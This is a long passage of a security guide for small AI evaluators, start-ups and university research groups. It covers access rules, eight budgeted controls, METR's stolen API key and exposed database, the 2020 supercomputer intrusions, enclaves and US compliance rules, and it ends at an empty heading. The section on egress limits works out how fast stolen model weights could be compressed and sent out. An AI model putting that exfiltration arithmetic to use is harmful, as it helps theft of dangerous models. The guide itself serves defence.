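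According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption could reward excessive security demands, because a developer might set requirements that no small evaluator can meet and then report that nobody was qualified. The Code's principles give grounds for objecting to such requirements, since they call for cooperation with civil society and academia and for "proportionate protection of sensitive information".

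Rules outside the EU cover access in less detail. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and is meant to contribute to an international standard for basic security. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers some of the same topics as the EU Code. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, has published a template for developers' safety frameworks that draws on both.

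The EU Code does not define "appropriate" access precisely. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum it requires and AL2 matches the current state of the art, but this is their interpretation, not a ruling by the Commission. An evaluator negotiating with a company that has signed the Code can still cite the 20 business days, and should get that period and the functions it needs written into the contract.

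## Controls a small nonprofit or start-up can run

An access agreement can require the evaluator to protect its logins, test questions and transcripts, but on a staff of 15 that work usually falls to someone who already has another job. Eight controls cover most of what such an organisation can manage. No trial has compared them, so the table ranks them by a judgement of how much harm each prevents per dollar and hour of work. That judgement is based on how attackers usually get in and on recent break-ins at AI organisations.

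| Control | What it stops | Money, first year | Staff time, first year | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing-resistant login | Use of guessed, reused or phished passwords | $2,368 | 28 hours | Try to log in to each service with only a password |
| 2. Managed, updated devices | Malware that steals files or open sessions | $2,700 | 88 hours | Compare the devices that logged in last month with the list of managed ones |
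| 3. Inventory of public-facing services | Break-ins through forgotten servers and apps | None | 32 hours | Open every address from a home network without logging in |
| 4. Short-lived, spending-capped API keys | Long or expensive misuse of a stolen key | None | 48 hours | Give a test key a $1 cap and try to exceed it |
| 5. Separate accounts for restricted work | Spread from an everyday account to the most sensitive files | $4,160 | 48 hours | Try to open a restricted folder from an everyday account |
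| 6. Central logs with alerts | Intrusions that last for months | $6,000 | 160 hours | Stage a suspicious login and time the response |
| 7. Tested backups | Permanent loss through ransomware or a failed disk | $1,200 | 40 hours | Restore a folder chosen at random |
| 8. Rehearsed incident plan | Delay and confusion after a break-in | None | 24 hours | Time how long it takes to cancel every key |

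The figures are for the 15-person evaluator. Yubico sold its basic hardware security key from $29 in 2026, so two for each person and two spares cost $928. Yubico's *YubiKey 5 NFC* costs $58, but the basic key is enough for logging in to websites.

The other prices are assumptions, which a team should replace with quotes. They are $8 per person per month for a password manager, $15 per person per month for software that manages and protects laptops, $500 a month for logs and $100 a month for backups. Each of the four people who do restricted work also gets an $800 laptop and a second account at $20 a month. The total of 468 hours, including 208 for setup, is also an estimate.

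### Logins and devices

Login protection is the first priority for a small organisation because a few days' work and a set of hardware security keys deal with most of the problem, while software updates are a continuing job. This holds even though Verizon found that 26% of breaches at small organisations began with an exploited software vulnerability, compared with 13% for misused credentials and 9% for phishing. A nonprofit that uses hosted email and documents can also leave much of the updating to its provider, but it has to protect its own passwords.

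Some services let a user who has lost a key sign in with a code sent by text message. An attacker can request the same code, so the evaluator should switch this option off and rely on the second key.

A hardware key protects the login but not a session that is already open. After a login, the browser stores a token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and malware can copy it. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's figures, attackers get past multifactor login about ten times as often by stealing tokens as by setting up fake login pages.

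Managed devices therefore come second. Management software installs updates automatically, and the evaluator can set its accounts to accept logins only from laptops that run the software. This also stops people from opening sensitive files on personal laptops, a common problem in research groups.

Staff can leak material even from a well-managed laptop. Verizon found that 67% of people who use AI services on work devices do so through accounts their employer does not control, and that they submit source code more often than any other type of data. An evaluator's staff might paste test questions into a personal chatbot account. The organization can pay for an approved account for them to use instead, which is cheaper than replacing a test whose questions have leaked.

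### Public services and API keys

Attackers find new servers within hours. Microsoft (2026) measured a median of 5.3 hours between the start of a container (a packaged application running in the cloud) and the first attempt to break into it. If a researcher puts a demonstration online in the morning and plans to add a login the next day, someone is likely to try to break in before the login is in place.

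The inventory should give each public website, server and app an owner and a closing date, and record which data each can read. Cloud bills and expense claims help find services that people forgot to mention. Closing an unused service is usually quicker than keeping it updated.

Default settings also need checking. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Opik, an open-source tool for testing AI applications, comes with its login switched off in the two standard installations. Anyone who can reach such an installation has full use of it. If an evaluator installed Opik on a public server and connected it to a developer's models, strangers could use the evaluator's access to those models.

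In October 2026 an intruder broke into the hosted version of Opik run by Comet, the company behind the software. The intruder used a key from an inactive account with no administrator rights to enter some of Comet's test workspaces, and obtained 29 of the company's API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet had no evidence that the intruder reached customer data.

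An exposed key needs to be cancelled, because deleting it from public view does not stop someone who has already copied it from using it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes a second attack on LiteLLM, the open-source library involved in the Mercor breach. In May its developers accidentally published a file containing a master key. They removed the file but did not cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to take over LiteLLM's code. The attacker then published a version that stole users' credentials. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, and within hours the attacker was checking which AI models the stolen cloud accounts could reach.

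If the master key had expired after 30 days, it would have been useless by the end of June. Expiry dates therefore help even a team that knows a key has leaked, because they limit the damage if someone forgets to revoke it.

An expiry date does little against a thief who uses a key immediately, so keys also need a spending cap. If a test is expected to cost $400, a cap of $800 leaves room for repeats, and an alert at $500 gives the team time to investigate. The cap will sometimes interrupt a legitimate test, so two people should be able to raise it.

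### Separate accounts, logs, backups and rehearsals

Each person who handles restricted files needs a second account used only for that work, and each administrator needs one used only for administration. Microsoft (2026) lists separate administrative access among the best safeguards against attacks, alongside phishing-resistant login. A second account on the same laptop gives only limited protection, because malware on the laptop could read the restricted files once the user opens them. The budget therefore includes four plain laptops without everyday email or chat.

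Central logs collect records from email, file storage, laptops and cloud accounts in one place, where an intruder who controls one system can't easily erase them. They take more staff time than any other control because somebody has to read the alerts. Six alerts are enough to start with:

- a new administrator
- a new rule that forwards mail
- a login from an unknown device
- a key that spends twice its usual amount
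- a change in who can open a restricted folder
- a system that has stopped sending logs

The mail alert is meant to catch intruders such as UNC6508. That group was active at one university for more than two years, so the evaluator should keep its logs for at least a year.

Backups rank low for the evaluator because they don't prevent theft. They matter more to the start-up, which could lose most of its value if it lost its weights. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon recorded, and the median ransom paid was $139,875, over 100 times the evaluator's annual backup bill. The backup should belong to a separate account that the everyday administrator cannot delete. Otherwise, an intruder with the administrator's login could destroy both copies.

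An incident plan can fit on two pages. It should list who can cancel each key, who will phone each developer, and how staff will communicate if they no longer trust their email. The team can rehearse it in a half-day exercise twice a year. A realistic exercise begins with a developer calling on a Friday evening to report that someone is using the evaluator's key on another continent.

### METR's precautions

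METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests unreleased models for several developers. It has published more about its own security than most organisations of its kind, so it is the best available example of these controls in practice.

In February 2026 METR described six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff put the level in the names of documents and chat channels, so nobody has to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know the model's real name. Only the researchers testing a model can query it or read its answers. More of the staff can see METR's methods and test software, much of which METR eventually publishes.

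New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a developer's name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen. Denying that METR has access to a particular model can also leak information, because people can then draw conclusions when staff refuse to answer. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses. These habits cost almost nothing, and a group of a dozen people could adopt them within a month.

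The technical controls cost more. METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, the standard that hardware security keys use, and most services also require an approved device. METR's computers install updates automatically and run only approved programs. Most systems send their logs to one place, where automatic rules flag possible break-ins, and alerts still unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior or to a wider group. Outside experts test the controls at least once a year. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examines whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a given date.

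### The stolen key and the exposed database

The account METR published describes its practices as of 17 February. The following month, an attacker stole one of its API keys. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed the theft and a second incident.

A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine outside METR's own systems, with an API key for publicly available models stored on it. The researcher deliberately put an app online behind a Google login, but the app was largely AI-written, and a flaw silently switched the login off, leaving the app open to anyone for several days. An attacker took the key, gave themselves lasting access to the machine, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is their commercial value, not a cash loss, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API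 Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out.

In early May someone warned METR that a second group of attackers was targeting it. The attackers seemed to want money and may have been after access to unreleased models. They made heavy use of AI agents as they scanned METR's public services, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff.

At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query function through its public website for test transcripts. A bug made it possible to read unpublished results, and the database contained some answers from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the function in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read private data.

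| What failed | What limited the damage | What could have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A METR key was on a personal machine | The key opened only public models | Accepting the key only from METR's network, so that the first outside attempt would fail visibly |
| The app's login switched itself off | The researcher had no access to sensitive material | An automatic daily visit that raises an alert if it gets in without logging in |
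| Nobody recognised the spending as theft | Nothing, for three weeks | A daily spending alert for each key |
| Sensitive answers were in a database for public models | Reading them required finding a bug | A check that rejects any record from a model missing from the public list |
| METR took the query function offline, then restored it with the bug | The attackers did not try it again | An outside test before restoring it |

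The most important control was separating ordinary access from sensitive access. If the March key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, the attacker could have used that model for three weeks. METR's login controls also seem to have worked, since it reports attempts to phish staff and reuse passwords but no stolen staff account.

The spending would have been the easiest failure to spot. The credits were worth $600,000 over 21 days, or roughly $28,600 a day, so at a steady rate an alert set at $2,000 a day would have gone off within two hours. But METR's own tests use large volumes of credits and produce many spurious errors, so its staff were used to strange readings. There was also no bill, and no way at the time to cap spending on such a key. An evaluator that accepts free credits should ask the developer for a cap, or at least a daily usage report for each key.

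An inventory based on METR's own cloud accounts would have missed the researcher's app. Researchers will keep using personal machines if the official process takes too long, so the practical remedy is to give them somewhere they can put an app online the same day, after a short review.

METR has since banned or restricted the use of its credentials on outside machines, introduced a security review for public apps, and added spending alerts where it can. It now runs public services on separate infrastructure from its internal systems, so a mistake in one should not expose the other. It also made its credentials expire sooner, shut down old systems, hired a security lead, and planned to hire a full-time engineer.

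METR's own investigation is the main evidence that nobody took anything sensitive. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft and made a separate assessment. METR had an obvious reason to play the incidents down but published several embarrassing details, including the restored query function. Other evaluators can learn more from this account than from a certificate.

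### What a limit on outgoing data protects

METR's published changes don't include an egress limit. This is reasonable for an evaluator, because such a limit barely delays the theft of a small file.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 140 gigabytes. The time to send a file is its size in bits, which is eight times its size in bytes, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The table gives the time at two speeds and under a limit of one gigabyte a day.

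| Item | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 140 days |
| Same model, compressed 16 times | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 2 hours | 9 days |
| Same model, compressed 100 times | 1.4 GB | 11 seconds | 19 minutes | 1.4 days |
| Adapter | 200 MB | Under 2 seconds | Under 3 minutes | Within the first day's allowance |
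| Evaluation set | 5 MB | Under a tenth of a second | 4 seconds | Within the first day's allowance |

The two compressed versions come from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They found that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them, if willing to use computing power to restore the model later. The lower figure is better supported. It comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, whose accuracy on a common knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. For a 70-billion-weight model, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals but did not report how well the restored model worked.

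Delay helps only if somebody might notice the theft in the meantime. If the defender has a chance p of noticing each day, and the transfer takes T days, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 10% and the limit is one gigabyte a day, a thief has practically no chance of getting the uncompressed model out unnoticed. The chance rises to 40% with 16-fold compression and 86% with 100-fold compression. If nobody reads the alerts, p is close to zero and the thief will eventually succeed whatever the limit.

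A start-up can make good use of a limit on how much data leaves its servers each day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. One gigabyte a day would serve about 33,000 users, so a small company that sells only text could apply the limit without disrupting its service. A company that generates images or video would need a much higher limit. The company also has to keep its weights on a few servers behind the limit, because someone could carry out a laptop that holds a copy, and an employee with physical access could copy the weights to a memory stick.

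Egress limits thus protect full-size weights, but not adapters, test questions or API keys, which are smaller than an ordinary day's email. They also don't protect research insights, which RAND notes can leak in conversation. To protect any of these, the defender has to stop the thief from opening the file, so the evaluator should spend its money on logins and separate accounts instead of egress limits.

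### A first-year plan and budget

The eight controls cost $16,428, but people cost far more.

| Item | Basis | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| The eight controls | Published price for keys, assumptions for the rest | $16,428 |
| Outside security firm on call | Assumed $1,500 a month | $18,000 |
| Outside test of the finished controls | Assumption | $15,000 |
| Half-time security lead | Half the midpoint of an advertised salary | $117,500 |
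| Total | | $166,928 |

The salary comes from *Lead Security Engineer*, a job advert that offers $210,000 to $260,000 for a full-time post. Taxes and benefits would be extra. Specialists who know AI systems can cost much more. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advertises $328,000 to $579,000, and the bottom of that range is about twice the evaluator's whole security budget.

Few qualified people want a half-time job, but two evaluators could share one full-time security lead. Sharing creates a new link between the two organizations, so the lead should have a separate laptop and accounts for each. Alternatively, the evaluator could have an existing engineer spend half their time on security and use the outside firm for difficult questions.

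In the first week, the lead should hand out the security keys, cancel unused accounts and API keys, and put caps on the rest. The 208 hours of set-up would take a half-time employee about ten weeks, so all eight controls could be working by the end of the third month. Restricted accounts should be ready before the first test of an unreleased model. The outside test fits best around the sixth month, when there is something to test and still time to fix any problems. Running the controls takes about five hours a week, which leaves time for these fixes and for developers' security questionnaires.

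If the evaluator can't afford a lead, $6,268 would still pay for the security keys, password manager, device management and backups. The inventory and key caps need only staff time, and the logs built into office software can provide a few basic alerts. Nobody would respond to alerts at night under this version, so the evaluator should not accept keys to models that lack safeguards unless the developer monitors their use around the clock.

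Nonprofits can also get free help. Microsoft's *The CyberPeace Institute is helping NGOs defend themselves* describes CyberPeace Builders, a programme that matches nonprofits with vetted volunteers from a pool of 1,500 security professionals at private companies. One volunteer found that some nonprofits had never switched on protections in products they already used. A volunteer could help the evaluator switch on such protections and could run its first rehearsal, but should not have access to virology questions or developers' keys.

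### The security level this reaches

After a year, with hardware keys, outside reviews and a quick response to incidents, the evaluator could plausibly meet SL1 and most of SL2 for the material it holds. Meeting SL2 in full would depend on the outside test, since one forgotten server can undermine the other controls. The evaluator could not claim SL2 for storing a developer's weights, because the plan doesn't include a protected server for them. METR, which has far more money, claims no RAND level in either of its accounts of its security.

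The evaluator could protect research insights and confidential information slightly better. METR's confidentiality levels and codenames meet part of ISL3 on the scale by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A small organisation can copy these measures even if it can't afford the staff monitoring and supplier checks that ISL3 also requires.

The plan would not stop several threats. An employee with authorized access to restricted files could still copy them, though the logs might show it afterwards. The SL3 threat model includes attackers with up to $1 million for one operation, six times the evaluator's annual security budget. Such a group could buy or find a software flaw that no update yet fixes. A supplier could also lose the evaluator's data.

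The AI agents that an evaluator tests are also a risk. METR's job advert describes agents that run untrusted code for days at a time, and it makes isolating them a central part of the job. An evaluator that lets models run programs needs an engineer who understands how to isolate them, and half of a security lead's time is probably not enough. Evaluators that only ask models questions can avoid this work.

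### When to decline custody

The cheapest way to protect a dangerous file is not to hold it. The evaluator should refuse to hold a file if its theft would cause serious, irreversible harm and the likely thief is more capable than the professional opportunist that SL2 is meant to stop. A set of harmless test questions meets neither condition, but an unreleased model with strong cyberattack capabilities meets both, as does detailed new data on what makes a virus spread between people.

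RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives an idea of what keeping the most dangerous models secure would require. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A nonprofit in a rented office cannot get closer to that level of security by buying better software.

An evaluator can often decline custody of the weights and still take on the project, because hosted access is enough for most evaluations. It can ask the developer to monitor the connection. It can also refuse information if the test doesn't need it, which might include the model's hidden reasoning, release date or training details. Refusing this information makes the evaluator safer and leaves it with fewer secrets to avoid revealing in conversation.

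Refusing has drawbacks. If the developer runs the tests itself and sends back the scores, the evaluator can't be sure that the developer used the right model or reported every result. The evaluator should therefore ask for a supervised room or for a government institute to host the testing before it accepts scores on trust. If none of these options works, it can publish that it was unable to test the model.

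Expected cost alone can sometimes settle whether an evaluator should hold a copy of a model or use hosted access. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the evaluator's copy is stolen, and the theft would cost the developer $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, about six times what the evaluator would spend on all its security. The model should stay with the developer unless holding a copy would make the research worth at least $1 million a year more than hosted access would.

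The start-up can't avoid holding its own weights, but it can limit where it keeps them. RAND recommends storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypting them in storage and in transit. The company can also refuse to keep customers' sensitive datasets after training ends. If it expects state agencies to try to steal its next model, it should work out the cost of protecting that model before training it. It might then train a less dangerous version, or seek a better-protected partner to hold the weights.

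An organisation that already holds a file it can't protect should return or delete it, along with any backups, and confirm this to the owner in writing. Until then, it can disconnect the machine that holds the file and lock the machine away.

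## Controls on university clusters, with the rules and shared services behind them

The university group can hand out hardware keys and tidy its shared folders, but a computing centre runs the cluster. The centre also serves chemists, engineers and economists, and has to follow university policy, funders' conditions and, in some cases, legal requirements. The group's main decision is therefore which of its work should go on the shared machines.

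### Why a shared cluster is hard to secure

A typical cluster has a few login machines, hundreds of powerful computers that do the calculations, and a large file system that all of them can read. Users log in from anywhere, put their programs in a queue and collect the results later.

Research teams span institutions, so the centre can't limit logins to laptops it manages. Users also write and install their own software, so allowing only approved programs to run, as METR does on its own computers, would stop much of the research. One mistaken permission on the shared file system can expose a folder to every user. Universities also buy fast links so scientists can move large datasets, and a 100 Gbit/s link can send a 70-billion-weight model in 11 seconds.

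Even routine updates are disruptive. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the University of Bath's cluster accepted jobs of up to a week in 2020, so emptying it for an update could take a week or more. Bath updated it about once a year. Davenport, a mathematician, led the university's response to an intrusion in 2020.

Centres can't simply copy each other's solutions either. In *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo (2024) notes that they run different applications and must follow different rules. Institutions also tend to work separately and consider some security information too sensitive to share.

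### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe. According to Davenport, they broke into systems in Germany first and then in the UK, where they probably entered through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ARCHER's operators took it offline on 11 May and had to replace every password and SSH key. An SSH key is a pair of files that lets someone log in without typing a password. The user keeps the private file and puts the public one on each system they want to reach.

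The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, found that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". This worked because researchers often have accounts at several centres, so one stolen private key may give access to several supercomputers. Users can protect a private key with a passphrase, but the SSH software doesn't require one, and the administrators of the other systems can't tell whether a key has one.

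Bath's cluster had about 400 users, half of them students, and was under attack from 3 May. Staff learned of the wider attacks late on 11 May. They stopped outgoing connections the next evening and took the cluster offline on 13 May, when they concluded that the intruders had compromised it. It came back online nine days later. Everyone who had used it during the attack had to change their university password.

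Bath found no evidence showing whether the intruders had taken anything. EGI (2020) confirmed that some of the centres had cryptocurrency-mining malware, but Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage. Davenport wrote that, as of June 2026, nobody outside classified circles knew how the hack had worked.

EGI had no evidence that the attacks had reached its federation's data centres, and RWTH Aachen's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) reported that the university's cluster seemed unaffected. The university told people with accounts at affected centres to change all the passwords and keys they had stored there, and not to use them anywhere else.

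Bath had a policy of keeping sensitive data off the cluster, which limited what an intruder could find. But such a rule works only if researchers have somewhere else to do sensitive work. A group that needs powerful chips to train a restricted adapter and has no approved place to do it will be tempted to ignore the rule.

Some things have improved since. Bath's new cluster has two interchangeable sets of control machines, so staff can update one while the other keeps running. NIST has also filled a gap in the guidance. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) laid out a common architecture for these systems. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) followed with a set of controls based on NIST's standard list for systems that need moderate protection. They adapted 60 of the list's controls to clusters, where security tools must not slow the calculations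 too much. The weakness that let the intruders spread is harder to remove. Davenport argues that SSH was suited to attackers outside the network and isn't fit for a world in which they already have a foothold inside it.

### An enclave for the restricted work

An enclave is a separated computing environment with its own accounts, rules and monitoring for sensitive work. It lets the centre leave the open cluster mostly as it is. The university could set one up in seven steps:

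1. Sort the files. Public models and ordinary experiments stay on the open cluster. The virologists' answers, the adapter trained on them and the transcripts of its replies go into the enclave.
2. Draw a tight boundary. Every component that stores, processes or transmits the protected data has to meet the stricter rules, as CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), guidance from a coalition of American academic computing centres, explains. The enclave should therefore be small. One server with eight AI chips, a storage server and a gateway would be enough to fine-tune many open-weight models.
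3. Name who may enter. The professor approves each person and sets an end date. Members log in through the gateway with a hardware key. The enclave accepts no SSH keys from the open cluster and allows no connections onward, which would have blocked the route that the 2020 intruders took between centres.
4. Control what comes in. Users put data and software in an inbox, and the centre scans them before copying them inside. A library of common research software, refreshed every week, saves users from having to request each package.
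5. Isolate the jobs. Each job gets a whole machine with no internet connection. The centre clears the memory and local disks before another project uses it.
6. Check what leaves. Scores and charts can leave once a second member of the group has looked at them. Weights, transcripts and training data stay inside.
7. Read the logs. The university's security office handles alerts, because it can see whether the same account is behaving oddly elsewhere. Once a month the owner of the data checks who opened which files, since an outsider wouldn't know that a particular student had no reason to open the virology answers.

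The check on outgoing files matters more than an egress limit, because an adapter is small enough to stay under the limit. The enclave's administrators could still copy anything in it. Sending logs of their activity to the security office would discourage copying, and confidential computing could reduce the need to trust them if the hardware supports it.

Many universities already have a similar enclave for medical records, which they must protect under the US health privacy law HIPAA. More than half of CASC's members upgraded an existing HIPAA environment when they had to meet new rules for genomic data. Building a new enclave on site takes at least a year, so the group should first ask whether the medical school has one it could use.

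A health-data environment may need two changes before it suits AI work. Its reviewers check outgoing files for patients' names, which an adapter doesn't contain, so they would need a separate rule that weights never leave. The environment may also lack AI chips. The price list for the University of Miami's enclave, in the university's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, mentions no graphics chips, and its largest option has 32 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory.

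Researchers will also need someone to explain the rules. Yang, Smith and colleagues (2022) surveyed users and found that most researchers and IT administrators did not have a good understanding of the main federal category of controlled information, or of how it related to other rules such as HIPAA. Their solution was a managed service that guides researchers through the process. A professor who had to interpret the rules alone might well decide that they didn't apply.

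### What NIST SP 800-171 requires and what it costs

The standard is NIST SP 800-171, which US agencies use for controlled unclassified information. The holder must protect this information even though it isn't classified. The standard covers access, encryption, monitoring, software weaknesses and incident response, among other areas. Revision 3 has fewer requirements than Revision 2 (97, down from 110), but the number of points an institution must document rose from 320 to 390.

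Since January 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has applied the standard to human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories. NIH accepts either revision. It uses the standard as a best practice and does not class the data as controlled unclassified information, according to the University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management*.

NIH applies it with some flexibility. COGR, an association of research institutions, reports in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that NIH refused to postpone the start date but lets institutions deviate from some controls. CASC adds that, as of July 2025, an institution that lacked some controls could satisfy NIH with a security plan giving dates for adding them.

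The published costs cover different things, so they can't be added up or compared directly.

| What the figure covers | Smaller institution | Larger institution |
|---|---|---|
| IT costs, from a COGR survey | $12,500 | $147,000 |
| Preparation and training, from the same survey | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Self-assessment for three years, federal estimate | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| The same with an outside assessor, federal estimate | $104,670 | $117,768 |
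| Project in the University of Miami's enclave | $100,000 in the first year, then $50,000 a year | Same |

The first four rows come from CASC, which warns that they leave out new hardware and software. CASC also says that centres that need fully isolated systems could face continuing costs of millions of dollars a year. In the COGR survey, a smaller institution is one that spends less than $100 million a year on research.

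Miami's price is the most useful for planning because a researcher would have to budget for it. Three years cost $200,000, plus up to $5,300 a year for computing. The $200,000 alone would take up 40% of a $500,000 grant. Miami also offers a less protected level for $25,000 in the first year and $5,000 a year after that, which might be enough for internal items but not for the virologists' answers.

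Renting from a cloud company is quicker, but CASC cites studies that put its cost at three to eight times that of on-site machines. The cloud may still be cheaper for a small enclave that is used only part of the year, because a cloud customer can pay by the hour, while an on-site server costs about the same whether or not anyone uses it. If the cloud costs eight times as much for a server in constant use, it is cheaper for a group that needs the server for less than about six weeks a year. If it costs three times as much, the limit is four months. The university would still have to manage the accounts, rules and incident response, because the cloud provider covers only some of the controls.

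### Whether compliance prevents breaches

Nobody seems to have shown that institutions that follow SP 800-171 suffer fewer breaches. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care, defence contracting and payment cards. There was too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were to tell which approach worked best. Counting breaches could also mislead, since better logs reveal more of them.

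The evidence is better for the narrower claim that organisations often say they comply when they don't. In the early years of HIPAA, the US health department relied mostly on self-assessment. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. Audits of defence contractors in 2019 found similar problems, including missing multifactor login, at companies that had been allowed to attest to their own compliance.

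Outside checks are not always reliable either. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some scanners used to certify payment-card security missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates. A developer deciding whether to trust a university's enclave should therefore ask for both the certificate and a demonstration, such as an attempt to copy a dummy adapter out of the enclave.

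Compliance can also take staff away from security work. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for university IT, told the Pentagon in August that its documentation requirements had this effect, and that institutions acting in good faith could read many of the controls in very different ways. EDUCAUSE represents the institutions that pay for compliance, so it has a reason to emphasise the burden. But some experts whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed shared a similar concern that organisations come to treat security as box-ticking.

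Small organisations find these regimes hardest to comply with. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told researchers and officials that the rules for defence contractors and classified work kept them out of the market, and small health providers struggled to write the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. Flexible rules let a university lock the one building that holds dangerous chemicals instead of fencing the whole campus, an example from Mitch and colleagues. But such rules don't necessarily help small organisations, because somebody has to analyse the risks and defend the choice. A group without a security specialist may be better off with a short list of fixed requirements, if it can afford them.

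### Who is obliged to act

Most of the American rules apply because of who funds the work or what data it uses. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) | Research institutions with at least $50 million a year in federal research funding | A research-security programme that includes cybersecurity | Final requirements pending |
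| NIH genomic data policy | Users of NIH's controlled-access human genomic data, whatever their size | SP 800-171, or a plan to reach it | In force since January 2025 |
| Pentagon cybersecurity certification (CMMC) | Contractors that hold controlled information, including universities | Proof that they meet SP 800-171 | November 2026 deadline for outside certification suspended |
| Export controls | Anyone who handles controlled technology | Limits on who may receive it, and often SP 800-171 | In force |
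| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | Incident reports and published safety information | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

NSPM-33 dates from January 2021, and universities still don't know exactly what it will require. EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026) explains that the guidance told institutions to be "consistent with" a NIST report that contains no requirements. EDUCAUSE and a partnership of research institutions and agencies therefore wrote a proposal. The proposal calls for a written plan, a review at least every three years and an assessment of how best to adopt 14 basic controls. Lead researchers would also confirm, with each grant application, that their teams understand their duties. An interagency group has recommended the proposal, but agencies have not confirmed that they will adopt it.

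Universities that wait for the final text may lose time for little benefit. UW–Madison began assessing its systems early because it expected to have to certify them as soon as July 2026. That date passed without final requirements, but UW–Madison's chief information officer said that university policy already required most of the controls.

The $50 million threshold is a three-year average. It also applies to nonprofit research institutions, according to CRA's *OSTP Releases Research Security Memo to Research Agencies; Begins Implementation Timeline* (2024), but the biology institute and the evaluator are probably too small to reach it. The institute would still have to meet NIH's standard if it trained a model on controlled human genomes. NIH's requirements could extend to more data, because the agency has drafted a broader policy on controlled-access data. The types of data that policy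 should cover are under consultation (CASC, 2026).

NIH requires individual researchers to complete research-security training for grant applications due on or after 25 May 2026, according to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*. Funders can also intervene directly. Bennet (2026), in *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities*, reports that in August the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit research partners it considered national security threats. By October, the Pentagon said that all 30 had cut those ties.

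Export controls depend on the technology, whoever funds the work. Miami tells its researchers that any project with items or information covered by the US arms-export rules must meet SP 800-171, even without federal money. It also treats a ban on publication or on foreign staff as a sign that the standard applies. US export rules have long been more lenient towards research that a group is free to publish, so the group should talk to the university's export-control office before promising a sponsor or developer to keep results secret.

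New York's RAISE Act will hardly affect universities. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that quotes the statute. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

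The law also exempts accredited universities in New York, "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026). A New York university that sold a model commercially could not count on the exemption for that activity, and the exemption doesn't mention universities elsewhere or independent nonprofits. California and Illinois have their own laws on the most advanced models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so universities there need to check their own state's text.

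The start-up would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours if it ever trained a model above the threshold. Stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue also have to register and publish a safety framework.

Of these duties, only those under export controls can arise simply because a group holds a dangerous adapter or the answers to a virology test. A university could comply with every rule that applies to it and still leave both on the open cluster. The group therefore has to make its own list of restricted items, because it can't rely on the compliance office to find them.

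### Services that universities share

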